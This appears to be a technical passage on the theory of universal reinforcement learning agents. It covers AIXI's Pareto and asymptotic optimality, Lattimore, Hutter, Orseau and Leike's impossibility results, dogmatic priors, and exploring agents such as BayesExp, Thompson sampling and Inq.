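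This still leaves open whether some policy could succeed on the histories it produces itself. In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) proved that no deterministic policy does so in all computable environments, at least for computable discounts.

Hutter argued that AIXI should not be blamed for failing where no agent could succeed. He proposed counting the fatal first choice as one wrong decision, not as the loss of all later rewards, and he expected AIXI to make wrong decisions less and less often in every relevant environment. The argument is reasonable for heaven and hell, where no evidence was available, but not for the two-button example, where the agent could have found the better button with a single press.

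Meulemans and colleagues list Pareto optimality and self-optimization among the properties of AIXI. Self-optimization holds only conditionally. AIXI is self-optimizing if some policy is, but no policy is self-optimizing in AIXI's own class of environments.

### Pareto optimality

Pareto optimality needs no such condition. A policy is Pareto optimal in a class if no other policy does at least as well in every environment of the class and strictly better in at least one. The Bayes-optimal policy is always Pareto optimal because, by definition, no policy has a higher value under ξ. A policy that did at least as well everywhere and better somewhere would have a higher value under ξ, by linearity and because every weight is positive.

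Hutter regards this as a minimum requirement, because one might happily accept a small loss in a few environments for a large gain in many. He therefore proves a stronger property, balanced Pareto optimality. For any policy π,

Σ_ν w_ν (V_ν^{π_ξ} − V_ν^π) ≥ 0,

where V_ν^{π_ξ} is the value of the Bayes-optimal policy. By linearity, the left side is the difference between the two policies' values under ξ. The weighted gains from switching to another policy can therefore never exceed the weighted losses.

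In the two-button case with γ = 0.5, switching from "always A" to "try B first" gains 0.5 where B pays and loses 0.25 where it does not. The weighted gain is 0.15 and the weighted loss is 0.175, so the switch lowers the weighted average. More generally, suppose a policy does worse than the Bayes-optimal one only in a 10-bit environment, where it loses 0.01. It can then gain at most 0.08 in a 13-bit environment and at most 0.00125 in a 7-bit one.

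Pareto optimality does exclude some policies in small classes. In the two-button class, for example, it excludes pressing B forever even after B has given no reward. A policy that tries B once and returns to A if B gives no reward does equally well where B is rewarded and better where it is not.

However, Leike and Hutter proved that every policy, even the worst, is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. Suppose a policy ρ dominates a policy π. Then the two policies must take different actions after some shared history. Consider an environment that first reproduces this history, then gives reward 1 forever if the agent takes the action π would take, and reward 0 forever otherwise. π does better than ρ in this environment, so ρ cannot dominate π. Leike and Hutter call this a "buddy environment". It is computable even if π is not, because a program needs to store only one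 finite history and one action.

For the policy that keeps pressing a useless B, the buddy environment gives no reward for the first press of B, but then a second press leads to heaven and a return to A leads to hell. One such environment is enough, even if it looks contrived, because Pareto optimality ignores the weights. The proof uses only simple environments with finitely many hidden states, so the result also holds for much smaller classes of environments.

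Balanced Pareto optimality takes the weights into account, and it excludes many policies once the weights are fixed. But the weights depend on the universal machine. Leike and Hutter take AIXI for one machine and construct an environment where its first action leads to hell and any other action leads to heaven. Another universal machine gives this environment a weight of 1 − ε. Under these weights, the original AIXI has a value of at most ε, while the best policy has a value of at least 1 − ε.

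They conclude that AIXI has no remaining optimality property that is both non-trivial and independent of the machine. Catt and colleagues acknowledge problems with Bayes-optimality but consider it the best criterion currently available. Both groups agree on the mathematics. Someone with good reasons for a particular prior can accept Bayes-optimality as the definition of acting well under that prior, much as *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* proposes to regard AIXI as optimal by construction. But neither kind of Pareto optimality provides a theorem that justifies the prior itself.

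## Why no agent, and least of all the pure mixture agent, is optimal everywhere

A self-optimizing policy has to do well after every history, including those it would never produce. No policy does this in the class of all computable environments. It is fairer to test an agent only on the history that its own actions lead to. Lattimore and Hutter defined a strict and a lenient version of this test, and proved that in several important cases no agent can pass.

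### Strong and weak asymptotic optimality

Let h_t be the history before step t when policy π acts in environment μ. The gap at step t is the optimal value minus the policy's own value:

G_t = V*_μ(h_t) − V_μ^π(h_t).

A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in a class of environments if G_t goes to zero in every one of them. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average (G_1 + … + G_n)/n goes to zero in every one. In stochastic environments, the convergence in either definition must hold with probability one.

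Strong optimality implies weak optimality, but a weakly optimal agent may make serious errors forever, as long as the errors become rare enough. Lattimore and Hutter believe that an agent needs this allowance because it may have to keep exploring to learn the true environment. They chose the weakest requirement of this kind that they thought still made sense, rather than a stricter one such as fewer than log n serious errors in the first n steps.

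In the two-button class with γ = 0.5, the policy "press B once, then keep the better button" is strongly optimal but not self-optimizing, while the Bayes-optimal agent is not even weakly optimal. Hutter's theorem therefore does not carry over from self-optimizing policies to strongly optimal ones, since a strongly optimal policy can exist for a class even when the mixture agent for that class is not optimal in either sense.

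Under both definitions, as under Hutter's, an agent caught in a trap counts as optimal there.

### What no policy can achieve

Lattimore and Hutter prove their impossibility results for the class of all deterministic computable environments. The results also hold for any larger class, because a policy optimal throughout the larger class would also be optimal throughout the smaller one.

| Policies | Guarantee they cannot have | Discount | Gap in the counterexample |
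|---|---|---|---|
| All deterministic policies | Strong | Any computable discount | At least 1/4 at every late step |
| Computable deterministic policies | Weak | Any discount | 1 at every step |
| All deterministic policies | Weak | γ_k = 1/(k(k+1)) | About 1/8 at every late step |

The argument against strong optimality uses an environment μ with two actions, up and down. Up always gives a reward of 1/2, and down always gives 0. A run of downs is "long" if it uses up more than a quarter of the discount weight remaining at its start. At γ = 0.95, a run of six is long, because 1 − 0.95^6 is about 0.265.

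Suppose π is strongly optimal. Its value in μ must then approach 1/2. But at the start of a long run of downs, its value is at most 3/8, because more than a quarter of the weight earns nothing and the rest earns at most 1/2. So π can make only finitely many long runs in μ, and none after some step T.

Now let ν be an environment that agrees with μ until step T. After that, up still gives a reward of 1/2 and down still gives 0, except that after a long run of downs, down gives 1 from then on. Since π never makes a long run after T, it receives the same rewards in ν as in μ, and its value is at most 1/2. An agent that switched to down at any later step would lose at most a quarter of the discount weight and earn 1 on the rest, for a value of at least 3/4. The gap is therefore at least 1/4 at every step after T. At γ = 0.95, the run takes five steps without reward, and switching to down has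 a value of about 0.774.

The policy π need not be computable, because a program for ν only has to store the number T and measure the length of a run. Measuring the length requires computing the discount, so the theorem does not cover γ_t = 2^−K(t), an incomputable discount that Hutter once suggested. Lattimore and Hutter think that strongly optimal policies probably exist for some incomputable discounts, but that such discounts would be pathological.

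### Why the proof needs a deterministic policy

Lattimore and Hutter's proof relies on their definition of a policy as a function from histories to actions, which makes every policy deterministic. When a deterministic policy begins a long run of downs in μ, the whole run already lowers its value. A policy that randomizes separately at each step can make the same run without its value ever dropping much.

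For example, suppose a policy plays down at step t with probability t^(−1/6), independently of its other choices. In μ its value goes to 1/2, because the chance of a down at any step within the horizon goes to zero. But the chance of six downs in a row starting at step t is about 1/t, and these chances add up to infinity. With probability one, the policy therefore plays six downs in a row infinitely often, and one such run would unlock the reward in ν. Convergence is slow, though, and at step one million the policy still plays down a tenth of the time, so its value in μ is only about 0.45.

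This example gets around only one counterexample, but randomization works in general when the horizon is bounded. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent In General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) presents an agent that is strongly optimal in all computable environments under that condition. *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Catt, 2022) therefore restricts the impossibility result for strong optimality to deterministic agents.

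### The environment that rewards doing the opposite

For a computable policy π, even weak optimality is impossible, and the proof is much shorter. A computable environment can run the program that computes π to predict its next action, then give a reward of 0 for that action and 1 for any other. The value of π is then always 0, while the optimal value is always 1. Lattimore and Hutter credit the idea to earlier work by Shane Legg.

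They left open whether a program with access to random numbers could be weakly optimal, but thought it unlikely. A small change to the environment rules this out for any policy whose action probabilities a program can compute from the history. The changed environment has two actions. At each step, it estimates the policy's action probabilities to within 0.01 and gives a reward of 1 only for the action with the lower estimated probability. The policy's expected reward is then at most 0.51 per step, while a reward of 1 is always available, so the gap never falls below 0.49.

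How much this matters in practice depends on the agent's environment. The counterexample environment is about as complex as the policy it defeats, so a 1,000-bit program has a counterexample of roughly 1,000 bits. Lattimore and Hutter point out that most worlds are not set up to defeat one particular agent. But if the environment contains another learner, the two could enter a race in which each needs to become more complex than the other. This construction does not work against AIXI because no program computes AIXI.

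### A horizon that grows with age

Weak optimality allows an agent to explore forever, as long as the fraction of its time spent exploring tends to zero. Whether an agent can meet this condition depends on how long each test has to be.

Under the discount γ_k = 1/(k(k+1)), the weight remaining from step t on is exactly 1/t, so half of it lies in the next t steps. Suppose μ gives a reward of 1/2 for up and 1/4 for down, and a policy plays down from some step n to step 2n. Even if the policy acts perfectly otherwise, its average gap from the optimal value over the first 2n steps is about 1/16. Half of this comes from the run of down itself, and half from the steps before n, when the run already lay within the agent's horizon and lowered its value.

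If π did this infinitely often, its average gap would keep returning to about 1/16 and could not go to zero. (Lattimore and Hutter's proof uses a cruder figure of 1/64.) A weakly optimal π must therefore stop making such tests after some step T. As before, let ν be an environment where such a test after T unlocks a reward of 1 for down. π never discovers this, so its value stays at or below 1/2. Playing down from step t onward would be worth about 5/8, because half of the weight falls on rewards of 1/4 and the other half on rewards of 1. The gap is about 1/8 at every late step, so the average gap cannot go to zero either.

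Under geometric discounting, a test of this kind has a fixed length. At γ = 0.95, an agent could play six downs at around each of steps 8, 16, 32 and so on. This would disturb fewer than 20 stretches of the first million steps. Lattimore and Hutter prove that a weakly optimal policy exists for geometric discounting, although it is not computable. They expected the negative result to hold for any computable discount whose horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age. Lattimore later proved this for deterministic policies.

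A growing horizon helped the mixture agent in ergodic Markov decision processes, but the class of all computable environments includes some that require a test as long as the horizon, however long it is. According to Lattimore and Hutter, dropping the discount and considering only environments whose total reward is at most 1 does not help either, because all the negative results still hold and the positive one no longer does.

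### Why AIXI stops exploring

The results above leave open the possibility that AIXI is weakly optimal under geometric discounting, where a weakly optimal policy exists. Hutter conjectured in his 2005 book that AIXI is weakly optimal in all computable environments. Laurent Orseau refuted the conjecture in 2010; *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (Orseau, 2013) is the journal version. The proof uses the fact that AIXI's estimate of its own value becomes accurate.

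In one deterministic environment μ, the agent has two actions, stay and search. Staying gives a reward of 1/2. Searching at step t starts a period in which the agent gets no reward, whatever it does. The agent then returns to where it was before the search. The period is long enough to contain all but a fraction 1/t of the remaining discount weight. At γ = 0.95, a search at step 1,000 leads to 135 steps without reward.

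Suppose AIXI searched infinitely often in μ. Whenever it begins a search at step t, its true value is at most 1/t. By on-policy value convergence, the value it expects must approach its true value, so the value it expects when it begins a search must go to zero.

But AIXI's expected value cannot go to zero. It is the highest value of any policy under ξ, so it is at least the value of always staying. That policy earns 1/2 in μ, so its value under ξ is at least half the current weight of μ. Since μ is the true environment and is deterministic, it assigns probability 1 to every percept that occurs, and its weight never falls below the prior weight w_μ. AIXI's expected value therefore never falls below w_μ/2. This contradicts the assumption, so AIXI searches only finitely many times.

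Let t_0 be a step after the last search has ended. A second environment ν behaves exactly like μ until t_0, but from then on a search leads immediately to a reward of 1 forever. AIXI cannot distinguish ν from μ without searching, so it stays and earns 1/2 at every step. The optimal value is 1, so the gap is exactly 1/2 from t_0 on, and the average gap converges to 1/2.

The agent may explore for a long time before it stops. If μ has a complexity of 20 bits, w_μ/2 is about one in two million, so the contradiction arises only after roughly two million steps, and only once the estimate is accurate enough. Orseau calls this the "good enough" effect because the agent eventually settles for what it has.

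The theorem holds for every choice of positive prior weights, as long as the class contains all computable environments and the discount is computable, so the conjecture would fail even with a better universal machine. Hutter's defense of AIXI in the heaven-and-hell example does not apply here, because the agent in ν could find the higher reward by searching at any time. But each search it made before t_0 lost it nearly all the reward within its horizon, so its decision to stop was reasonable. Lattimore and Hutter found the result surprising because people normally assume that a Bayesian agent balances exploration and exploitation in a principled way.

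### The dogmatic prior

In Orseau's example AIXI may search many times before it gives up. Leike and Hutter showed that for some universal mixtures it never explores at all. Their construction starts from any universal mixture ξ, any computable policy π and any small number ε > 0. They define an environment ρ that produces percepts with the same probabilities as ξ for as long as the agent follows π. After the first departure from π, every reward in ρ is 0 forever. They then combine the two:

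ξ′ = ½ρ + (ε/2)ξ.

This mixture is also universal because it gives every environment at least ε/2 times the weight that ξ gave it. Leike and Hutter call the corresponding prior dogmatic because fear of hell makes the agent follow π as if it were an ideology.

By their theorem, if the agent has followed π throughout a history h, and the value of π under the original mixture, V_ξ^π(h), is above ε, then the action π takes after h is the only optimal action under ξ′.

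The proof compares the value of continuing with π to the value of departing from it. While the agent follows π, ρ and ξ assign the same probability to everything it sees, so the odds of ρ to ξ stay at 1 to ε. If the agent continues with π, its value is the same under both and, by assumption, greater than ε. If it departs from π, its value is 0 under ρ and at most 1 under ξ, so the weighted average is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. With ε = 1/32, departing is worth at most 1/33, even if it would bring the maximum reward at every step under ξ.

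The condition refers to the value the agent expects from π under ξ, which converges to the true value of π along the agent's history. So if the true value of π is 0.1 and the estimate never falls to 1/32, the agent follows π forever. If the estimate falls to ε or below, the theorem no longer applies and the agent may stop following π.

As a predictor, ξ′ is almost as good as ξ. For ε = 1/32, each environment keeps at least 1/64 of its weight, which adds at most six bits to the bound on log loss. On a deterministic sequence, this allows at most six more wrong guesses. The same change of mixture can permanently determine how an acting agent behaves. Changing the universal machine therefore adds only a bounded number of errors for a predictor, but Leike and Hutter conclude that no such invariance theorem can hold for AIXI.

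They give the example of an agent that earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly and 0 otherwise. Let π be a policy that gets only every third bit right. With a prior dogmatic about π, AIXI also gets a third of the bits right, which is worse than flipping a coin. It may learn to predict perfectly which of its guesses will fail and still make them, because it expects any other guess to lead to hell, where the reward is always 0. The exception is an agent that cares only about the next reward. It ignores the later rewards it would lose in hell, so it does learn to predict the sequence.

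In a bandit problem, where the agent repeatedly chooses among several levers with unknown rewards, a dogmatic prior can likewise make it keep pulling any given lever that sometimes gives a reward. Bayesian agents for smaller classes of interactive environments have the same weakness if their prior weights can be chosen freely. Ergodic Markov decision processes with a growing horizon are again an exception.

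### What remains of objective optimality

A suitable mixture can also make AIXI imitate a policy π whose value sometimes drops very low, at least until the remaining rewards carry little weight. Leike and Hutter choose a number of steps k after which less than ε of the discount weight remains. There are finitely many histories of up to k steps, and the value of π under ξ is positive after each of them. They set the threshold in the dogmatic prior below the smallest of these values, so AIXI copies π for all k steps. AIXI's initial value then differs from that of π by less than ε in every environment, computable or not. For γ = 0.95 and ε = 0.01, 90 steps are enough.

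This also affects the measure of intelligence that Shane Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007. It scores a policy by its average value over all computable environments, weighted by simplicity, which is essentially its value under ξ. If AIXI and the measure use the same machine, AIXI has the highest possible score by definition. But Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI for a different machine can score within ε of the lowest possible. For any computable policy, including one that does nothing, there is also a machine on which it scores within ε of the highest possible.

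If the agent has a fixed lifespan of m steps, a mixture can even make all policies equally good. Leike and Hutter describe a universal machine that reads m random bits before anything else, then swaps the agent's two available actions at each of the first m steps where the corresponding bit is 1. From the agent's point of view, its choices then don't affect the probabilities of what it will see during its life. Every policy is therefore optimal, and AIXI's behavior depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

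A commenter in an online discussion of *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* concludes that almost every policy is Bayes-optimal for some universal prior, so one can say little in general about how much a Bayesian agent will explore. This is a fair summary of the theorems if "almost" is read as allowing for their conditions. Calling an agent Bayes-optimal under a universal prior therefore puts very few limits on its behavior unless one also specifies the universal machine that defines the prior.

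### Whether a natural machine would help

One could object that nobody would choose such a prior, because the dogmatic machine has π built into it and the scrambling machine has no program of m bits or fewer. Leike and Hutter agree that we should regard both machines as unnatural, and hope that their results will guide the search for a natural one.

A rough estimate supports the objection. On an ordinary machine, the rule "if the agent ever departs from π, all rewards are 0 forever" takes extra bits to state. If it takes ten, an environment with this rule starts with about 1/1,000 of the weight of the same environment without it. A rule that rewards departure forever takes about as many bits, so the two partly offset each other. To keep an agent on a policy worth 0.5 when the alternative would otherwise be worth 0.9, the probability of ruin must exceed 4/9, which is far more than one such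 rule contributes. But the estimate is not a proof, because it considers only one pair of rules, and an environment can punish an unfamiliar action in infinitely many other ways.

A natural machine is also hard to define. One proposal is to require short translation programs in both directions between the chosen machine and a reference machine. This would exclude the scrambling machine for long lifespans, since by Leike and Hutter's estimate it needs m extra bits to run a program written for the reference machine. But it would not exclude a dogmatic machine whose policy π is simple, such as "always press A". That machine needs only about log₂(1/ε) extra bits to run the reference machine's programs. The translation program in the other direction has to describe π, ε and the reference machine, but it can be short. The proposal also leaves open how to choose the reference machine.

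In 2010, Markus Müller tried to do without a reference machine by finding a natural way to weight universal machines. He considered a random process that moves from one machine to another, with higher probability when the translation program is shorter. The weights would have come from a distribution over machines that this process leaves unchanged, but he found that none exists. In 2015, Leike and Hutter still saw no prospect of a solution.

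Participants in the online discussion *versions of aixi can be arbitrarily stupid* disagree about what to ask for instead. One grants that there is a "fuzzy domain" of good universal priors, as opposed to ridiculous ones. Another suggests that even if no prior is correct for everyone, one may be right for a particular person, and that it could somehow be extracted and built into a machine. Neither gives a definition that would let someone check whether a given prior qualifies.

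Training does not solve this problem for every prior. If a trainer forces the agent to depart from π once and the agent receives any reward, that immediately rules out ρ, which gives that percept probability 0. But one can just as easily construct a prior under which only departures after step T lead to hell. Training before step T provides no evidence against that prior, and afterward the agent follows π as before.

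A natural machine, if someone found one, could make AIXI's early behavior much more sensible, but AIXI would still not be asymptotically optimal, because Orseau's theorem applies to every universal mixture. Leike and Hutter argue that both failures occur because a discounting agent has to start exploiting early, when it still relies heavily on its prior, and without further exploration the prior's biases remain. They suggest adding a separate exploration rule, which would sometimes make the agent take actions that are suboptimal under its own mixture.

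## Agents that explore enough to regain a guarantee

An agent with a separate exploration rule must try unfamiliar actions often enough, and for long enough at a stretch, to discover any better policy. But it gives up reward while it explores, so an agent that explores too much never benefits from what it learns. Several rules balance these two demands, and the kind of optimality they reach depends on how the agent decides to explore.

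### Random bursts

The 2011 paper in which Lattimore and Hutter proved their impossibility results also describes an agent that is weakly optimal under geometric discounting. It uses no mixture. Instead, it works through a fixed list of all deterministic computable environments and acts as follows:

- At each step t, with probability 1/t, it starts a burst of exploration that lasts until step t + log t.
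- During a burst, it picks every action at random, by a coin flip if there are two.
- At all other times, it finds the first environment on the list that fits the whole history, and takes the action that would be optimal there.

With natural logarithms, the agent starts about 14 bursts in its first million steps on average, and together they take up roughly 100 steps. A burst also lowers the agent's value shortly before it begins, because the value includes future rewards. At γ = 0.95, only a burst within the next 45 steps can lower the value by more than 0.1, and on average fewer than 1,000 of the first million steps are that close to a burst. The average loss from exploring therefore goes to zero.

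The rest of the proof concerns the agent's current model, the first environment on the list that fits the history. An environment that contradicts the history can never fit it again, so the agent only moves forward through the list. It never moves past the true environment μ, which always fits, so after finitely many changes it keeps one model ν forever.

This final model need not be μ. But suppose that acting optimally for ν fell short of the optimum on average. Then the agent would fall short by some fixed amount at so many steps that the burst probabilities 1/t sum to infinity over those steps. With probability one, bursts would begin at infinitely many of them. At each of these steps, μ and ν must predict different percepts within the horizon, either on the path that is optimal in μ or on the path that is optimal in ν, because otherwise the best plan in ν would also be nearly best in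 μ. A burst that follows a path of n actions on which they differ would rule out ν, and with two actions to choose from, it follows that path with probability 2^−n. Over infinitely many bursts, this happens at least once with probability one, so ν could not have been the final model.

Lattimore and Hutter's proof, as written, covers only the path that is optimal in μ, which is not always enough. Suppose "up" gives reward 1/2 in both environments, while "down" gives 0 in μ and 1 in ν. The optimal path in μ always takes "up", so it never contradicts ν. Taking "down" once does contradict ν, so the same argument works if the proof also covers a path that takes "down".

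The bursts of exploration have to keep getting longer. If the agent explored in single random steps, each with probability 1/t, it would explore at both step t and the next with probability about 1/t². These probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability one the agent would explore twice in a row only finitely often. It would then fail in an environment where two downs in a row unlock a permanent reward, but only after the last time it explores twice in a row. Bursts of any fixed length fail in the same way when the environment requires a longer run.

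No fixed burst length is enough, even for a single discount rate. At γ = 0.95, if up gives a reward of 1/2, it is worth playing as many as 13 downs to reach a permanent reward of 1, since 0.95^13 is about 0.51. If up gives only 0.1, it is worth playing as many as 44, and the number keeps rising as the reward for up approaches zero. A burst length of log t eventually exceeds every such number, but it grows very slowly. If six downs in a row unlock the permanent reward, the expected number of such runs during bursts reaches one only after about 300 million steps.

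Lattimore and Hutter note that fixed Martin-Löf random sequences could replace the coin flips, which would make the policy deterministic. They warn that this may not extend to stochastic environments, citing Hutter and Muchnik's finding that convergence can fail on individual random sequences. They expect their theorem to extend to discounts whose horizon grows no faster than log t. They also believe that AIXI would become weakly optimal if it explored in similar bursts.

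### Measuring what there is to learn

A random burst of exploration doesn't use what the agent already knows. In the two-button case, an agent that chose by coin flip would keep pressing B after it had found B useless. A Bayesian agent can instead calculate how much it expects to learn from a plan.

The usual measure is information gain, the relative entropy between the weights after the plan and the weights before it. If h is the present history and h′ the longer history at the end of the plan, the gain is

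Σ_ν w(ν | h′) · ln [ w(ν | h′) / w(ν | h) ],

where w(ν | h) is the updated weight of ν. The agent computes the expected gain with the mixture's own probabilities. In the two-button case, where a paying B has prior weight 0.3, pressing A has an expected gain of 0. The first press of B settles the question and has an expected gain of 0.61. After that, neither button has any.

Under ξ, the expected total of the gains over the agent's whole life is at most the entropy of the prior, Σ_ν w_ν ln(1/w_ν). Because of dominance, their expected total in the true environment μ is at most 1/w_μ times their expected total under ξ. These bounds are useful only if the entropy is finite, and the usual weights 2^−K(ν) shrink too slowly for that. Cohen and colleagues therefore use weights proportional to 2^−(1+δ)K(ν) for some small δ > 0.

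If every plan has a low expected gain, this also limits the mixture's error about actions the agent does not take. The expected gain of a plan is the weighted average, over all environments, of the relative entropy between that environment's predictions and the mixture's if the agent follows the plan. No term in this average is negative, so the relative entropy for μ is at most the expected gain divided by the current weight of μ. For example, suppose no plan of a given length has an expected gain above 0.0001, and μ has a weight of 0.01. Then the relative entropy for μ is at most 0.01 whatever plan the agent follows, and by Pinsker's inequality, the mixture's probability for any event differs from μ's by at most about 0.07.

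Solomonoff's bound covers only the consequences of actions the agent actually takes. Once the most information the agent could expect to gain over a given number of steps is close to zero, the mixture also predicts the consequences of every plan the agent could follow over those steps.

### BayesExp

Tor Lattimore used this idea in BayesExp, an agent from his 2013 thesis work. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2017) describes it as AIXI with a knowledge-seeking component, which pursues information instead of reward. BayesExp explores in the most informative way when the highest expected information gain is above a threshold that falls toward zero over time. Otherwise, it acts like the Bayes-optimal agent. Lattimore proved that BayesExp is weakly optimal in all computable stochastic environments.

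Suppose the threshold at step t is 1/√t. In the two-button case, BayesExp presses B at step 3, when the threshold first drops below the expected information gain of 0.61. If the prior weight on B giving a reward is only 0.01, the expected information gain is 0.056 and BayesExp presses B at step 319. With γ = 0.5, the Bayes-optimal agent never presses B in either case.

A rough count shows why the agent does not end up exploring most of the time. Suppose each exploration phase lasts one effective horizon. Every phase that begins by step t has an expected gain above the threshold at t, so the expected number of these phases is at most the prior's entropy divided by w_μ times that threshold. Multiplying this bound by the horizon gives a bound on the expected number of exploring steps. As a share of all steps so far, the second bound goes to zero if the horizon divided by the threshold grows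 more slowly than t.

The horizon must therefore grow more slowly than the agent's age. BayesExp needs no random choices, so this requirement agrees with the negative result for deterministic policies whose horizon grows in proportion to their age.

BayesExp is not strongly optimal for any computable discount, because no deterministic policy is. As the threshold falls, smaller gains are enough to start a new exploration phase, so the phases may continue forever. Each phase lowers the agent's value while it lasts.

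### Thompson sampling

William Thompson proposed Thompson sampling for bandit problems in 1933. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) adapts it to arbitrary environments. The agent has no separate exploration rule and instead picks an environment at random, with probabilities equal to the current weights. It follows that environment's optimal policy for one effective horizon, then picks again. The horizon leaves out a fraction ε_t of the discount weight, and ε_t shrinks toward zero over time.

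The agent explores because it sometimes picks an environment in which another action earns more reward than its usual one. In the two-button case, it presses B when it picks the environment where each press of B gives a reward with probability 0.3. If that environment has a weight of 0.01, the agent takes 100 picks on average to select it. Pressing A leaves the weights unchanged, so the chance of selecting it stays at 0.01 on each pick until the agent presses B.

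An agent that keeps to its choice of environment for a whole horizon is much more likely to complete a long sequence of exploratory actions than one that picks again at every step. If an environment with a weight of 0.01 gives a reward after six downs, the first agent has a one in 100 chance of completing them per attempt, and the second has a one in 10^12 chance. In 2010, Ortega and Braun proposed picking at every step and proved convergence for finite classes under two further assumptions that Leike and colleagues consider quite strong.

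The guarantee for Thompson sampling is asymptotic optimality in mean. For every environment μ in the class,

E[ V*_μ(h_t) − V_μ^π(h_t) ] → 0,

where h_t is the history before step t when the agent's policy π acts in μ, and the expectation is over these histories. The gap always lies between 0 and 1, so this is equivalent to saying that the probability of a gap above any fixed ε goes to zero.

Strong optimality implies optimality in mean, but weak optimality does not. An agent that is certain to fail at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on can be weakly optimal, yet its expected gap at those steps never shrinks. Optimality in mean does not imply weak optimality either. Suppose an agent fails at every step from 2^k to 2^(k+1) with probability 1/k, independently for each k. Its chance of failing at any given step goes to zero, so it is optimal in mean. But with probability one it fails for infinitely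 many of these stretches, and at the end of each one its average gap is at least 1/2. Cohen and colleagues describe Thompson sampling as weakly optimal, but the theorem Leike and colleagues prove for it is about optimality in mean.

The theorem holds for every countable class that contains μ and for every summable discount, including those with a growing horizon. It gives no convergence rate, and Leike and colleagues think concrete rates are probably impossible for classes this large.

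The proof uses the agent's random choice of policies to extend agreement between environments to policies the agent rarely follows. The weights eventually settle, and finitely many environments then hold almost all of the weight. Because of merging, these environments come to agree in their predictions for the agent's actual behavior. The agent also has a positive chance of acting optimally for any one of them. If that chance is at least c at every pick, the agent follows the same environment's policy on two consecutive picks with probability at least c², which is long enough to cover a full horizon from any step in between. So if the environments' predictions for this policy differ by d, their predictions for the agent's actual behavior differ by at least c²d. With c = 0.01, the predictions for actual behavior must agree to within 0.00001 to guarantee agreement to within 0.1 about the optimal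 policy for each of these environments.

Once each of these policies has nearly the same value in all the environments, it hardly matters which environment the agent picks. Suppose it picks ρ. The best policy for μ is worth almost as much in ρ as in μ, and the best policy for ρ is worth at least as much in ρ as the best policy for μ. The best policy for ρ is also worth almost the same in μ as in ρ, so the agent loses little value in μ by following it.

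Thompson sampling is not strongly optimal. For a counterexample, take a class containing an environment μ, in which up gives reward 1/2 and down gives 0. For each k, the class also contains an environment ν_k that is the same as μ except that after six downs in a row, starting at step k or later, down gives reward 1 forever. Suppose μ is true and γ = 0.95. Six downs starting at step s without that reward rule out ν_k for every k up to s. The later ones keep a positive combined weight, so the agent is certain to pick one eventually and try another run. After the first down of each run, it is committed to at least five more, which puts its value at least 0.11 below the optimum. With probability one, this happens infinitely often, so the gap does not go to zero. But as s grows, the combined weight of the remaining alternatives shrinks, and so does the chance of a run at any given step, so the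 gap does go to zero in mean.

### Inq

Until 2019, nobody knew whether any policy could be strongly optimal in all computable stochastic environments. Cohen and colleagues then introduced the Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner (Inq) and proved that it is strongly optimal in all of them if its effective horizon stays bounded.

Inq usually takes the Bayes-optimal action. It explores by joining "expeditions". An m-step expedition is a plan for the next m steps, with a response to every possible percept, that has the highest expected information gain of all such plans. At every step, Inq considers expeditions of every length m, including those that began k steps ago for each k below m. It takes the next action of a given expedition with probability

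min{ 1/(m²(m+1)), η · G },

where G is the gain that the expedition promised when it began and η is a positive constant. The first term limits how often Inq follows long expeditions. For each m there are m possible starting times, so their combined probability is at most 1/(m(m+1)), and these numbers add up to 1 over all m. With whatever probability remains, Inq exploits.

Inq never commits to a whole expedition, so to complete an m-step expedition it must randomly choose that expedition's next action m times in a row. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this seems inefficient, but if an agent locked itself into long expeditions, its value would repeatedly collapse.

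The proof first shows that the probability of exploring goes to zero. If Inq follows an expedition with probability p at each step, it completes the expedition with probability at least p^m, and the expected gain is at least p/η. Each start therefore adds at least p^(m+1)/η to the expected information gain. The total gain is finite, so the expected sum of p^(m+1) over all time is also finite, and with probability one p goes to zero for every m. Since the cap 1/(m²(m+1)) is fixed for each m, p can go to zero only if the expected gain does. The total probability of exploring also goes to zero, because the caps keep the contribution of very long expeditions small.

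The link between information gain and prediction now applies, because the weight of μ stays above some positive number with probability one. As the best m-step information gain vanishes, the mixture becomes accurate about every plan of m steps. If the horizon is bounded, one value of m covers all but a small part of the discount weight at every age. The mixture then estimates the value of every policy almost correctly, including those Inq rarely follows, so the Bayes-optimal action is close to optimal in the true environment. The probability that Inq takes Bayes-optimal actions for m steps in a row goes to 1.

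This last part of the proof fails when the horizon grows. The mixture becomes accurate over any fixed number of steps, but the number of steps that matter may grow faster than Inq can learn about them. Cohen and colleagues tentatively suspect that no agent with an unbounded horizon can be strongly optimal in all computable environments.

### Why the impossibility proof does not cover Inq

The 2011 impossibility proof for strong optimality depends on the drop in value when a deterministic policy begins a long run of down actions in μ, where only up is rewarded. Inq avoids this drop because it chooses at random at every step whether to take down again. Thompson sampling is also random, but it makes one random choice and follows it for a whole horizon, so after the first down the rest of the run is certain, as it is for a deterministic policy.

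Inq adjusts its exploration to what remains unknown, unlike a fixed schedule of random downs. Suppose its class contains only μ, with weight 0.9, and one environment ν, with weight 0.1, where six downs unlock a reward of 1 for the seventh. Playing up does not change the weights, so every expedition of at least seven steps keeps its expected information gain of 0.33. With η = 1, Inq devotes up to one seventh of its steps to exploration. From any given start, the probability of completing the seven-step expedition never falls below (1/392)^7, about one in 10^18, and longer expeditions that begin with the same actions raise it. Inq is therefore certain to complete the seven steps eventually. It then knows which environment it is in and stops exploring.

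The example also shows how late a guarantee in the limit may take effect. Until the test is complete, Inq keeps losing reward to pointless downs if μ is true, and stays far below the optimum if ν is true.

### Inq in grid worlds

Cohen and colleagues also compared an approximate version of Inq with BayesExp and Thompson sampling in simulation. The agents moved around grids of 10 × 10 and 20 × 20 cells. One cell contained a dispenser that gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75 whenever the agent entered that cell. The results were averages over 50 runs with γ = 0.99 and η = 1. All the agents planned only six steps ahead, using a search with 600 random samples instead of exact planning.

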